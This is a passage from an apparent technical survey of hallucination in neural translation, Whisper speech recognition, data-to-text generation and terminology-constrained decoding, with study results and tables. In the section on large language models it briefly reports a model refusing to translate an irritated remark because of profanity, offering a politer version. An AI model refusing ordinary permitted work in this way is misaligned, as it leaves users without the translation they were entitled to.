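Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is the candidate, and the exponents set the weight of each term. The middle term, the probability of the source given the translation, should be very low for an invented sentence. Phrase-based systems also used this reverse translation probability and a separate language model. Choosing among the 50 candidates with this score raised BLEU outside medicine only from 12.5 to 13.0. One likely reason is that the candidates were often very similar, so a good translation may not have been among them.

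Both remedies are soft constraints, which a system learns or is asked to meet but may still violate. The phrase-based decoder's marks were a hard constraint that every output had to meet.

### Finding and replacing hallucinated translations

Developers can also catch hallucinations before users see them. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, compared ways of doing this under more ordinary conditions than a sudden change of subject. They trained a German–English system on almost four million sentence pairs and had it translate 1.3 million other sentences from the same sources. Professional translators then examined 3,415 translations that at least one detection method had marked as suspicious.

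The translators found that 60% of these were correct, and most of the rest contained ordinary errors. Only 294, or 9%, were hallucinations. Some were loops, and others were fluent but partly or wholly unrelated to the source. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

The best detector that did not need a human translation was the system's own confidence. The detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the $L$ words of its output:

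$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P(y_k \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}, x).$$

A low average means that the network gave its own translation a low probability. The score takes no extra computation, and it did about as well as COMET, a trained scoring program that needs a human translation to compare with the output.

More elaborate methods did worse. A version of COMET that needs no human translation was good at finding ordinary errors, but it missed more than half of the hallucinations that COMET itself caught. Almost all the translations flagged for heavy attention to the end of the source sentence were correct, though many researchers had taken such attention as a sign of hallucination. This fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that networks often attend to the end of the source when they need little information from the source.

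The collection also allowed a check on the copying that Raunak and colleagues had produced. Of 44 distinct translations unrelated to their source, only 4 were exact copies of a training sentence. The others contained long stretches common in the training text, so memorised text probably still played a part, but a filter for exact copies only would miss most of these translations.

Guerreiro and colleagues then tried to replace the flagged translations. For each one, they had the system translate the sentence ten more times with random parts of the network switched off, and kept the version that the reference-free COMET scored highest. COMET was good at choosing among alternatives, even though it is bad at finding hallucinations. In a test on 200 flagged translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85% and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its original level. Nearly all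 the translations that were correct at the start stayed correct.

The researchers conclude that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation, because a slightly altered copy of the same network usually translates the sentence properly. Translations unrelated to the source were the hardest to repair. The repair method is in effect a small pipeline in which one stage flags sentences and another picks replacements, and an engineer can inspect what passes between them.

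This method works only if the network's confidence is low when it hallucinates, which may be less true of better systems. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) tested eight conventional neural systems on translating 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English. A separate detector was trained on artificially corrupted translations, and its judgements were compared with each system's confidence. Low confidence tended to coincide with suspected hallucination in the weakest systems, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.44, but the correlation was only about −0.1 in the strongest. Most of the suspect translations that remained in the strongest systems' output therefore had high confidence.

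The evidence for this is weak. Nobody checked the detector's flags by hand, and the detector is known to flag harmless synonyms. Unlike Guerreiro and colleagues, the study also summed log-probabilities without dividing by sentence length, so a translation could get a low confidence score just because it was long. The possibility still matters a great deal, because confidence is the easiest safeguard to use.

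### Translation by large language models

Large language models can translate well without special training, but they can also do many other things when asked to translate, which changes the form their hallucinations take. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reports findings from Language Weaver, a commercial translation business, and sorts the unwanted text by how far it departs from the source.

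Loops and meaningless repetition still occur. Sometimes the model does not translate at all. Given an irritated remark about a file that would not open, one model replied that it did not feel comfortable translating strong profanity and offered to help with a politer version. Another, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, explained that a numerical fraction needs no translation. Models also add remarks to otherwise good translations, such as "Certainly!" or a label naming the language.

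A user will notice most of these, but a correct translation with one or two extra words is the hardest to spot. An English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's programme. The addition may well be true, but the source sentence does not name a country, and the difference could matter in a political or legal text. A program can catch a changed number by comparing the digits on both sides, but no equally simple test exists for a plausible extra phrase.

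Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained small additions of this kind. The first was a program trained to rate translation quality and then trained further on artificial examples of added text. It raised no false alarms but found only 4 of the 22. The second used word alignment, the technique behind the phrase table, to look for two or more neighbouring words in the output that matched nothing in the source. It found 17 but also flagged 59 translations that contained no such addition. The five additions it missed were all single words, such as the Italian for "breathtaking" in a description of a sea view.

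Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages, such as the several Italian words needed for the English "get". A few came from additions that a good human translator would also make. Vasileva and Sim give the example of "Al's was around the corner", which a model translated with the Italian for "Al's shop". A strict rule that every output word must match a source word would forbid the added word. Phrase-based systems could add such a word only if a row of the phrase table already included it.

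The researchers selected the examples in these test sets, so the sets don't show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination rates in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model that Google released in 2024. They had it translate about 900 English sentences into each of four languages and used another language model to judge the results. The second model classed 19% of the Chinese translations as hallucinations, 29% of the Russian, 31% of the Japanese and 42% of the Arabic.

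The count includes empty answers, answers in the wrong language and refusals, many of which a user would spot at once. A model with two billion parameters is also tiny by current standards, so these rates probably far overstate the problem in leading systems.

The experiment is more useful for what it suggests about the cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing. The researchers found a small group of features that were active when the model began to translate. Amplifying one of these features cut the hallucination rate from 19.15% to 10.42% for Chinese and from 42.48% to 29.47% for Arabic, even though it had been found using only Chinese translations. Switching off a group of such features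 in one layer raised the rate by 48 percentage points.

Amplifying the feature also made the model write more of the phrases it usually uses to introduce a translation. This suggests that many of its failures happen at the start, when the model does something else instead of translating. A network that can only translate can't fail this way, because it has no other task to switch to. Many of these failures are therefore quite different from those of Müller and colleagues' system, which began a sentence in the right language but then stopped following the source.

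### Text from recordings without speech

Any network that writes one word at a time can invent text, whether its input is a sentence, a table of data or a recording. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, works much like a neural translator, with an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

Recordings without speech make a clean test for invented text because the correct transcript is empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 recordings of noises, animals, machines and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Some outputs credited a community of volunteer subtitlers.

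These phrases very probably come from online videos, which often end with thanks or subtitle credits while nobody is speaking. If the training data pairs such text with music or silence, the network learns to output it when the audio contains no speech. This resembles the mismatched pairs in translation, and it likewise produces a few stock phrases repeatedly.

The length of a recording also affected the rate, more than the type of sound did. The rate was 52% for one-second clips, 12% for ten-second clips and 62% for thirty-second clips.

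Non-speech sounds can also cause errors in transcripts of real speech. The researchers took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. With 30 seconds of added sound, 44.5% of the transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from their list of common hallucinations.

How often Whisper hallucinates on ordinary speech depends heavily on the recordings and on what counts as a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) cites *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) for a rate of about 1% of transcriptions, with a higher rate in recordings that have long pauses. Roughly 38% of those hallucinations were potentially harmful or misleading.

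Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) report in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* that human annotators found invented text in 23.8% of 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts of company earnings calls. Part of the difference is that these annotators also marked single invented words, such as an extra "was".

### Fixing Whisper from outside and inside

One remedy is to put a separate stage back in front of the network. Barański and colleagues used a speech detector, a small program that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, and passed only those parts to Whisper. On speech with added sounds, the share of transcripts with a detected hallucination fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript, fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. It can exceed 100% because a long invented passage may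 contain more words than the speech.

A simpler remedy was to delete loops and any phrase on the researchers' list from the finished transcript. This lowered the word error rate to 17.1%. It also lowered detected hallucinations to zero, but only because the researchers used the same list to detect them. Combining the two remedies gave the lowest word error rate, 6.5%.

Whisper estimates whether a recording contains speech, but it uses the same decoder that writes the transcript, so a decoder error can make both the transcript and the estimate wrong. A separate speech detector does not depend on that decoder, and an engineer can listen to the audio it removed.

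Two 2026 papers instead change Whisper's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between recordings on which Whisper hallucinates and those on which it does not. It then shifted a few of those features (10 for large-v3) away from the hallucinating pattern. The hallucination rate on recordings without speech fell from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3, and from 72.63% to 14.11% for a smaller version.

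This intervention also raised large-v3's word error rate, from 2.11% to 3.70% on clear English speech and from 4.02% to 7.58% on harder English recordings. The increase was much larger in Chinese, where the rate of wrong characters on two test sets rose from about 10% to 60% and 66%. The researchers think this is partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech, since inserting it without any steering already made Chinese transcripts worse.

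Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead of the half that processes sound. They recorded its internal numbers on sounds that led to invented text and on sounds that Whisper had correctly left blank, and calculated the directions in which the two groups differed most. While Whisper runs, their method removes the part of the internal state $h$ that lies along those directions:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B.$$

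The rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. The researchers applied the change only when Whisper estimated at least a small probability that the recording contained no speech. Across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 3.74%.

They also compared their method with a separate speech detector. On large-v3, which hallucinated on 47% of the sounds on average, the detector reduced the rate to 5.24% and the internal change reduced it to 4.09%. But on recordings of clear English speech, the internal change made Whisper reject 2.86% as containing no speech and raised the word error rate from 4.06% to 6.17%. The system with the detector rejected none and had an error rate of 2.67%. The internal change needs no second model, but the detector looks like the better choice for most purposes.

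The two 2026 papers counted hallucinations differently, so their rates are not comparable. Aparin and colleagues found that unmodified large-v3 hallucinated 96% of the time on a collection of city sounds, counting a hallucination whenever either of two internal scores suggested speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a rate of 76% on the same collection, counting any text that remained after a filter based on one of those scores.

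A speech detector also helps little when the invented words fall in the middle of real speech. Jasiński and colleagues tested methods for finding these hallucinations and rated each with F1, a score that is high only if a detector finds most of the hallucinations and raises few false alarms. Whisper's own confidence measures reached only 23.6%, whereas confidence was the best signal in the translation system that Guerreiro and colleagues studied. Language models that read the transcript without a correct version for comparison reached 32.8%.

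A small network trained on the decoder's internal values did much better, with an F1 of 62.1%. It found two-thirds of the transcripts with invented text, and 58% of the transcripts it flagged did contain some. Even so, this detector, the best text-based one and a language model given the correct transcript for comparison all missed the same 12% of the hallucinated transcripts. Almost all of these contained a single invented word, such as "was" or "the", which nobody could have recognised as invented without hearing the recording.

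## A direct comparison: generating text from data

Müller and colleagues' phrase-based system invented far less text than their neural one on unfamiliar subjects. But the two systems had almost nothing in common, so the result does not show whether separate stages keep the output faithful or whether networks invent more than phrase tables however they are arranged. A better test is to build a pipeline and an end-to-end system from the same networks.

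Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, ran such a test on data-to-text generation, the task of describing structured data in ordinary sentences, as in weather reports and match summaries. They used WebNLG, a public collection of 25,298 short English texts that each describe up to seven facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Massimo Drago, club, Calcio Catania". Five of the 15 topics appear only in the test data, so the researchers could also measure performance on topics absent from training.

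### The five stages

The pipeline uses four networks and a set of rules, and each makes one kind of decision. Suppose the data contain three facts about the football manager Massimo Drago: he manages AC Cesena, and his clubs include SSD Potenza Calcio and Calcio Catania. If every stage works correctly, the pipeline processes these facts as follows.

1. Ordering. A network lists the relations in the order in which the text should mention them: club, club, manager. Ordinary code then fetches the matching facts.
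2. Sentence structure. A network groups the facts into sentences. Here the clubs go into one sentence and the current job into another.
3. Wording. A network writes a template, with placeholders for names and with verbs in their dictionary form. The sentence about the job becomes "ENTITY-1 be currently manage ENTITY-4", with notes on tense attached to the verbs.
4. References. A network replaces each placeholder with a name or pronoun. The text has already named Drago, so the sentence becomes "He be currently manage AC Cesena".
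5. Final forms. Rules derived from the training data correct the verbs and articles: "He is currently managing AC Cesena."

The networks are limited in what they can add, because the ordering network outputs only relation names and the wording network never writes a person's name. But the wording network can write a phrase that no fact supports, and any stage can drop a fact, because the pipeline has no equivalent of the phrase-based decoder's rule that it must cover the whole source.

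The researchers built the pipeline once with transformers and once with GRUs, an older type of network that reads its input one word at a time. They also trained an end-to-end system of each type, which received all the facts as one string and wrote the finished text.

### What the comparison found

Two of the researchers checked each system's texts for the same 75 sets of facts, without knowing which system had written which text.

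| System | Texts with added facts | Texts with every input fact | BLEU, topics in training | BLEU, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, GRU | 1% | 67% | 55.8 | 38.6 |
| Pipeline, transformer | 8% | 68% | 56.4 | 38.9 |
| End-to-end, GRU | 41% | 47% | 57.2 | 6.3 |
| End-to-end, transformer | 53% | 39% | 50.8 | 5.9 |
| Human writers | 12% | 99% | | |

The end-to-end systems added facts far more often, and the gap is much too large to be chance, even with only 75 texts per system. Yet the end-to-end GRU had the highest BLEU score of any system on topics it had trained on.

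On new topics, the end-to-end systems often wrote about the wrong subject. Given facts about Ace Wilder, a singer and songwriter born in Sweden in 1982, the end-to-end transformer wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." Both pipelines wrote that Wilder was born in Sweden and was a songwriter, but left out the other two facts, whose relations had not appeared in training.

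Omissions were the pipelines' main weakness. With GRUs, 77% of the texts still had all their facts after the ordering stage, 73% after the sentence-structure stage and 67% at the end. Later stages cannot restore a lost fact, but an engineer can at least see which stage dropped it.

### What else differed between the systems

The pipelines had rules that the end-to-end systems lacked. One rule copied a name from the data when it had not appeared in training, and others wrote out dates and numbers. On new topics, the reference network alone produced the right name or pronoun 7% of the time, compared with 50% for simple copying. Names make up a large part of such short texts, so the copying rule could account for much of the BLEU gap between 39 and 6.

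The networks themselves handled new topics badly. They put the facts in an acceptable order about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a random order. A pipeline that chose its orders, groupings and templates at random scored 41.5 BLEU on new topics, higher than either neural pipeline.

Another system in the comparison, Melbourne, helps separate the effect of copying names from the effect of using several stages. It used one network to write a whole template with placeholders, then copied in the names. Its BLEU score on new topics was 33.3, close to the pipelines' scores, but it added facts to 19% of its texts. This suggests that copying names explains most of the difference in BLEU but only part of the difference in added facts. Copying also depends on the design, because it needs a step where names are still separate from the sentence around them.

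The pipelines also had more training material, because people had annotated the correct output of the intermediate stages. The end-to-end networks were trained only on the facts and the finished texts.

Readers' ratings gave a less clear result than the hand check. Thirty-five crowdworkers rated on a seven-point scale how clearly each text expressed its data. On new topics, the GRU pipeline scored 4.67 and the end-to-end GRU 3.03. But the transformer pipeline scored 3.64 and the end-to-end transformer 3.81, a difference that was not significant. Most texts had only one rater, so these averages are noisy.

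### Pretraining reverses the result

Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, kept the end-to-end design and changed the training. They started from T5, a network that Google had already trained to fill gaps in a large collection of web text and to do tasks such as translation and summarisation. This general training, called pretraining, included no tasks that involved describing structured data. They then fine-tuned T5 on the WebNLG examples.

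A T5 with 770 million parameters scored 63.9 BLEU on the topics seen in training and 52.8 on the new ones, while the transformer pipeline scored 56.4 and 38.9. T5's advantage on the new topics depended on its size, as the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored 38.8 there, about the same as the pipeline.

Human raters also judged 500 texts, half of them on new topics, for whether they conveyed the same information as human-written ones. On new topics, 90% of the larger T5's texts did, compared with 66% for the previous best system on this data, which had a separate planning stage. For a fact giving the christening date of the ship Aidastella, the planning system wrote "was inaugurated", while T5 wrote "was christened". A network trained on only 18,000 examples has little chance of learning what an unfamiliar relation means, but one pretrained on much of the web has probably already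 learned the word.

Pretraining worked better for some networks than others. Keymanesh, Benton and Dredze (2022), in *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?*, tested a fine-tuned T5 and a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a larger collection. T5 scored 48.4 on relations it had trained on and 43.5 on new ones, a modest drop. GPT-2, given only three examples in its prompt, scored 26.7 and 23.7.

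Some pretrained networks also invented facts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had experts check 75 texts on familiar WebNLG topics. In 33% of them, a fine-tuned BART, a small pretrained network, stated facts that the data did not support. Llama 3, a much larger language model with no special training for the task, did so in 7%.

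Kale and Rastogi did not build a five-stage pipeline from pretrained networks, so their result leaves open whether stages would have helped T5 too. In *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?*, Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in both designs. In the staged version, separate calls to the model ordered the facts, divided them into sentences and wrote the text, while others checked each result and sent back corrections. The end-to-end version was a single prompt with five examples.

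Three of the researchers rated 100 texts from each system without knowing which system had produced them. On a seven-point scale for avoiding added facts, the end-to-end system scored 6.98 and the staged one 6.97. For avoiding omissions, the scores were 6.97 and 6.98. Both systems scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected an advantage for either. The WebNLG texts may also have been in GPT-4.1's training data, since they have been public for years.

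### How often recent models misreport data

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of that problem by building new data from little-known facts about Czechia and Slovakia. Nine open models described sets of one to nine facts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. Another language model, Kimi K3, judged the results.

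The two largest models added unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of their texts. No other kind of error, such as a missing fact or a reversed relation, appeared in more than 1.3% of them. The rate of unsupported information was 1.3% to 2.4% for medium-sized models and 3.6% to 12.8% for small ones. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Kimi K3, which scored the texts, was more lenient than the human annotators on a sample that both scored.

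The researchers also swapped names and dates to make some of the facts false, which tested whether a model would write information from its pretraining instead of the information in the data. Llama 4 Scout did this when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, giving the true year, 1620. Such cases were rare. On average, false data lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

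Larger and messier data are harder to describe accurately. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used real data from public websites, such as five-day weather forecasts and phone specifications. They note that in 2024, 76% to 86% of the texts that several open models wrote from such data contained at least one error. The table gives the average number of errors GPT-5.1 found per text in the new tests.

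| Data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about one subject | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey results | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Charts | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.11 | 0.36 |
| Phone specifications | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 6.10 | 4.47 |

These counts include misleading wording as well as false statements. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is no longer close to the best model available, so current leading models probably make fewer errors.

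The table's last column is strong evidence that training data matters. The researchers took 100 inputs of each kind, made many smaller or slightly altered versions of them, and had a larger model write a text for each. Training the small model on the results reduced its errors on every kind of data, without adding any stages. Training it only on WebNLG raised its errors on weather data from 6.10 to 16.66 per text, so the extra examples have to resemble the task.

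Most of the remaining errors were misreadings of the data. The best small models averaged 1.13 incorrect facts per text, but only 0.05 statements that the data could neither confirm nor refute, the category closest to hallucination.

### Design or training data

For descriptions of a few facts, scarce training data seems to explain most of the faithfulness that end-to-end systems lost in 2019. With the same end-to-end design, pretraining and larger networks have since reduced the share of texts that add facts missing from the input from about half to under 1% in the best case, although the two figures come from different data and different judges. The pipelines added few facts even with the same limited examples, so their stages did protect faithfulness. The stages seem to have kept small networks faithful, as broad training later did for large ones.

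Explicit steps may still be useful when even a low rate of invented facts is unacceptable. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had language models write an ordinary Python program that turns facts into text without running a neural network. Experts found no invented facts in 100 of the program's texts, but found major ones in 5% of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote directly. Both systems left out facts in 6% of their texts. Finding no inventions in 100 texts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

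Readable rules can still produce false statements. Warczyński and colleagues had earlier used Llama 3 to write thousands of short rules, and the resulting program invented facts in 13% of its texts, compared with 7% for Llama 3 itself. They suspect that some of the texts used to create the rules contained invented facts. A rule that contains a false statement repeats it every time the rule runs.

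Stages also remain attractive for data too large for a model to read at once. In *EpiNarrate*, Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) summarise COVID-19 projections that can run to millions of numbers, covering different vaccination policies, age groups, states and weeks. They found that leading language models gave inconsistent and fragile summaries when prompted directly. Their system first calculates only valid comparisons, such as those between two scenarios that differ in exactly one respect. It then selects the most surprising results, and a language model writes the summary from those. The language model can still introduce an error, but a reader can check each number against the calculation behind it.

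## Making a system use prescribed words

Some clients need a translation to use particular words as well as convey the right meaning. A "pull request", for example, is a programmer's proposal to merge new code into a shared project. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, note that Spanish-speaking developers use the English term, while a general-purpose translation system may write "solicitud de extracción". Developers would understand this phrase, but it does not match their software or its documentation. A software company might therefore require "pull request" to stay in English in all its Spanish translations.

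A translation system can treat a requirement to use prescribed words as a hard constraint, which the translation procedure enforces on every output, or as a soft constraint, which the model may fail to meet. An instruction in a prompt to keep "pull request" in English is a soft constraint. So is an instruction in an agent's prompt, but a limit in the agent's harness can be a hard constraint.

Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018) write in *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints* that companies often care more about getting brand names and product terms right every time than about the general quality of the translation, so a soft constraint is not enough.

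In a phrase-based translation system, an engineer could prescribe a term with a dictionary entry. To keep "pull request" untranslated, the engineer added a row to the phrase table with the term on both sides, and had the decoder use only that row wherever the two words occurred together. The decoder had to translate every source word before it finished, so the term had to appear in the output. Each use of the row covered one occurrence in the source, so the decoder wrote the term once for each time it occurred there.

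A neural system has no phrase-table row that sets the translation of a term, and training it on more sentences with "pull request" makes the term more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. One early workaround replaces the term with a tag before translation and puts the term back afterwards. Hasler and colleagues point out that this requires training data that contains tags, and that the network has to translate the rest of the sentence without the term as context.

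### Forcing words into the search

Another way to guarantee a term is to change the search instead of the network. Having beam search keep a huge number of candidate translations and return the best one that contains the term would rarely work in practice. A candidate with an unexpected word gets a low probability, so the search would usually drop it long before the end of the sentence.

*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) introduced grid beam search, which protects partial translations that contain required words by keeping them in separate groups, called banks. If the output must contain $C$ required words, the search keeps $C+1$ banks. Bank 0 holds partial translations with no required words, bank 1 holds those with one, and so on. The required phrase "pull request" counts as two words, so it needs three banks.

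Suppose the English sentence is "Open a pull request". The search could go like this:

1. The network's favourite first word is "Abre" ("open"), which goes into bank 0. The search also tries starting the term at once, and puts "pull" into bank 1.
2. "Abre una" goes into bank 0 and "Abre pull" into bank 1. The only word that may follow "pull" is "request", so "pull request" goes into bank 2.
3. "Abre una solicitud" goes into bank 0 and is the network's favourite so far. "Abre una pull" is much less probable, but it goes into bank 1, where it does not compete with the favourite.
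4. "Abre una pull request" goes into bank 2, where it easily beats "Abre pull request".

The search returns the best finished translation in the last bank. The network's probabilities still determine where the term goes and what the other words are.

This method is slow because every required word adds another full beam. Neural systems also split rare words into pieces, and each piece counts as a required word. In tests by Post and Vilar, three randomly chosen words came to about four pieces on average. For a sentence of $N$ words, a beam of $k$ candidates and $C$ required pieces, the work grows in proportion to $NkC$. An alternative method from the same year keeps a group of candidates for every possible combination of required pieces, so its work grows in proportion to $Nk2^C$.

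Grid beam search groups candidates into banks by how many required words they contain, regardless of which ones, so candidates with different words compete for the same places in a bank. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) argues that this biases the order in which the words appear, and proposes a version that removes the bias while keeping most of the speed.

### Sharing one beam among the banks

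Post and Vilar's method, dynamic beam allocation, keeps a single beam of fixed size. At each step, it collects candidates from three sources: the $k$ most probable continuations overall, every partial translation extended by each required word it still lacks, and every partial translation extended by its own most probable next word. It then sorts the candidates into banks and divides the beam's places among them. If a bank has too few candidates to fill its share, the spare places go to the nearest banks with candidates left over.

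A beam of size 5 with 4 required words has five banks with one place each. Early in the sentence, there might be eight candidates, five with none of the required words and three with one.

| Required words used | Candidates | Places at first | Places after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last three banks are empty, so their three places go to other banks. Bank 1 is the nearest to all of them and gets two, so it has room for all its candidates. The remaining place goes to bank 0. The search then keeps the best two candidates in bank 0 and all three in bank 1.

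The method also has a rule for terms of several words, such as "pull request". If a candidate contains "pull" but the next word is not "request", the search counts "pull" as unused again, so the decoder can use "pull" on its own early in a sentence and still write the full term later.

This is a hard constraint because no candidate may produce the end marker until it contains all the required words. The phrase-based decoder has a similar rule, but it applies to source words instead of output words.

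With a beam of 10, the method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence no matter how many words it had to include. That was about three times as long as an unconstrained search.

### Terms that do not fit the sentence

The search receives only the required words, with no information about which source words they translate, but it still places most of them well. Post and Vilar took random words from human translations, forced the system to include them in its output, and compared their positions in the two texts. The correlation was 0.82.

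The procedure guarantees that the required words appear in the output, but not that they belong there, as one of the paper's examples shows. The German sentence says that someone is reported to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. Without constraints, the system mistranslated the German verb and wrote "One should have been a high-ranking member from Berlin". Requiring "is said to" made its output identical to the human translation. Requiring "Hamburg", however, produced a fluent but false sentence about a member from Hamburg, and requiring "weak" produced "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin".

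Another common fault is translating the same word twice. Hasler and colleagues had a system translate "It already has the budget" into German with "Budget" as the required word. It wrote "Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt" (roughly, "The budget already has the budget"), which includes both the required word and the system's own translation, "Haushalt". A phrase-based system avoids this because a row of its table links the required word to the source words it replaces.

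Hasler and colleagues used the network's attention weights to restore the link. Their decoder writes a required term only when attention is highest on one of the source words for that term. It then sets the attention on those words to zero so that the network does not translate them again. This method translated the sentence about the budget correctly. On one set of English–German test sentences, the output contained 610 repeated stretches of text without the link and 471 with it, compared with 443 when there were no required terms.

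This decoder was also faster. With up to two terms per sentence, it ran at 69% of the speed of an unconstrained search, while constrained decoding without the link ran at 20%. But translation quality dropped slightly because attention sometimes falls on a neighbouring word, as Koehn and Knowles had found. Allowing up to two extra words around each term raised the BLEU score from 27.8 to 28.5 but reduced the speed to 21% of the unconstrained speed.

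Prescribed words can also cause grammatical errors, because a glossary usually lists a word in its dictionary form, while many languages change the ending to suit the sentence. *Training Neural Machine Translation To Apply Terminology Constraints* (Dinu et al., 2019) reports two errors that constrained decoding made in German. Required to use "humanitär" for "humanitarian" in a sentence about "this humanitarian situation", it wrote "dieser humanitär", without the necessary ending or any word for "situation". For "arrest", it put the required noun, "Festnahme", directly before "festzunehmen", a verb with the same meaning.

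Dinu and colleagues add that most earlier tests used only sentences where the human translation contained the term and the unconstrained system had missed it. In ordinary use, a system often produces the right term or a suitable variant on its own, and forcing the dictionary form can then only make the sentence worse.

### Training a network to copy supplied terms

Dinu and colleagues tried teaching the network to use a glossary, rather than changing the search. They inserted the prescribed translation into the source sentence directly after the term it translates, so "All alternates shall be elected" became "All alternates Stellvertreter shall be elected". Each word also carried a number: 0 for ordinary words, 1 for the source term and 2 for the prescribed translation. In a second version, the German word replaced "alternates".

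The training data consisted of 2.2 million English–German sentence pairs, plus marked copies amounting to about 10% of the data. A term was marked only if the human translation contained the prescribed word, so the network could learn that a word marked 2 belongs in the output. The test used terms that had not been marked in training, because success on these would mean that the network had learned to copy whatever word it was given.

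The test terms came from Wiktionary and IATE, the European Union's terminology database. The table gives the time within which 99% of sentences finished.

| System | Wiktionary terms used | IATE terms used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glossary | 76.9% | 76.3% | 0.19 s |
| Constrained decoding | 99.5% | 82.0% | 0.68 s |
| Trained, term added | 90.7% | 92.9% | 0.19 s |
| Trained, term substituted | 93.4% | 94.5% | 0.19–0.20 s |

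The trained networks were as fast as a network with no glossary, but they missed between 5% and 10% of the terms. Some of these misses were probably good translations. For "arrest", the network wrote only the verb "festzunehmen", which is correct German but not the prescribed noun. It also added the correct grammatical ending to "humanitär".

This flexibility helped the translations overall. Dinu and colleagues ran a second test that included sentences whose human translations used a variant of the prescribed term. Compared with the system without a glossary, constrained decoding lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 on Wiktionary terms and 1.3 on IATE terms. The network that received the added term matched that system on Wiktionary terms and scored 0.4 higher on IATE terms.

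The 82.0% for constrained decoding is surprising, since it should enforce every term. The beam in this test had only five places. With 20 places the figure rose to 99%, but the search became much slower. The paper does not explain the failures. The search may have reached its maximum length before placing every term and returned an unfinished translation. If so, enforcing the terms also depends on the surrounding program, which needs a rule for what to do when the search fails.

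### The WMT terminology tasks

Most recent systems use large language models, which can take a glossary in their prompt. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests how well such systems follow a glossary. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems, submitted by 13 teams, that translated single sentences from software documentation into German, Russian and Spanish. Each sentence came with a glossary, usually of one or two terms.

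The best systems used almost all the prescribed terms. One that apparently prompted OpenAI's o3 model with the terms used 99.1% of them, but only 49.2% when it received a list of ordinary words instead of the proper glossary. A system called laniqo reached 99.3% by generating 100 candidate translations and choosing one based on both quality and term use. But its translations were less similar to the human ones than the o3 system's were, with an average chrF++ score of 61.7 compared with 71.0. This metric resembles BLEU but mainly compares short sequences of characters.

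Long documents were harder. Teams also translated annual reports from Hong Kong's central banking authority between English and Chinese, in extracts of up to 2,000 English words, with a glossary of up to 1,000 entries for each report. The organisers scored terms with

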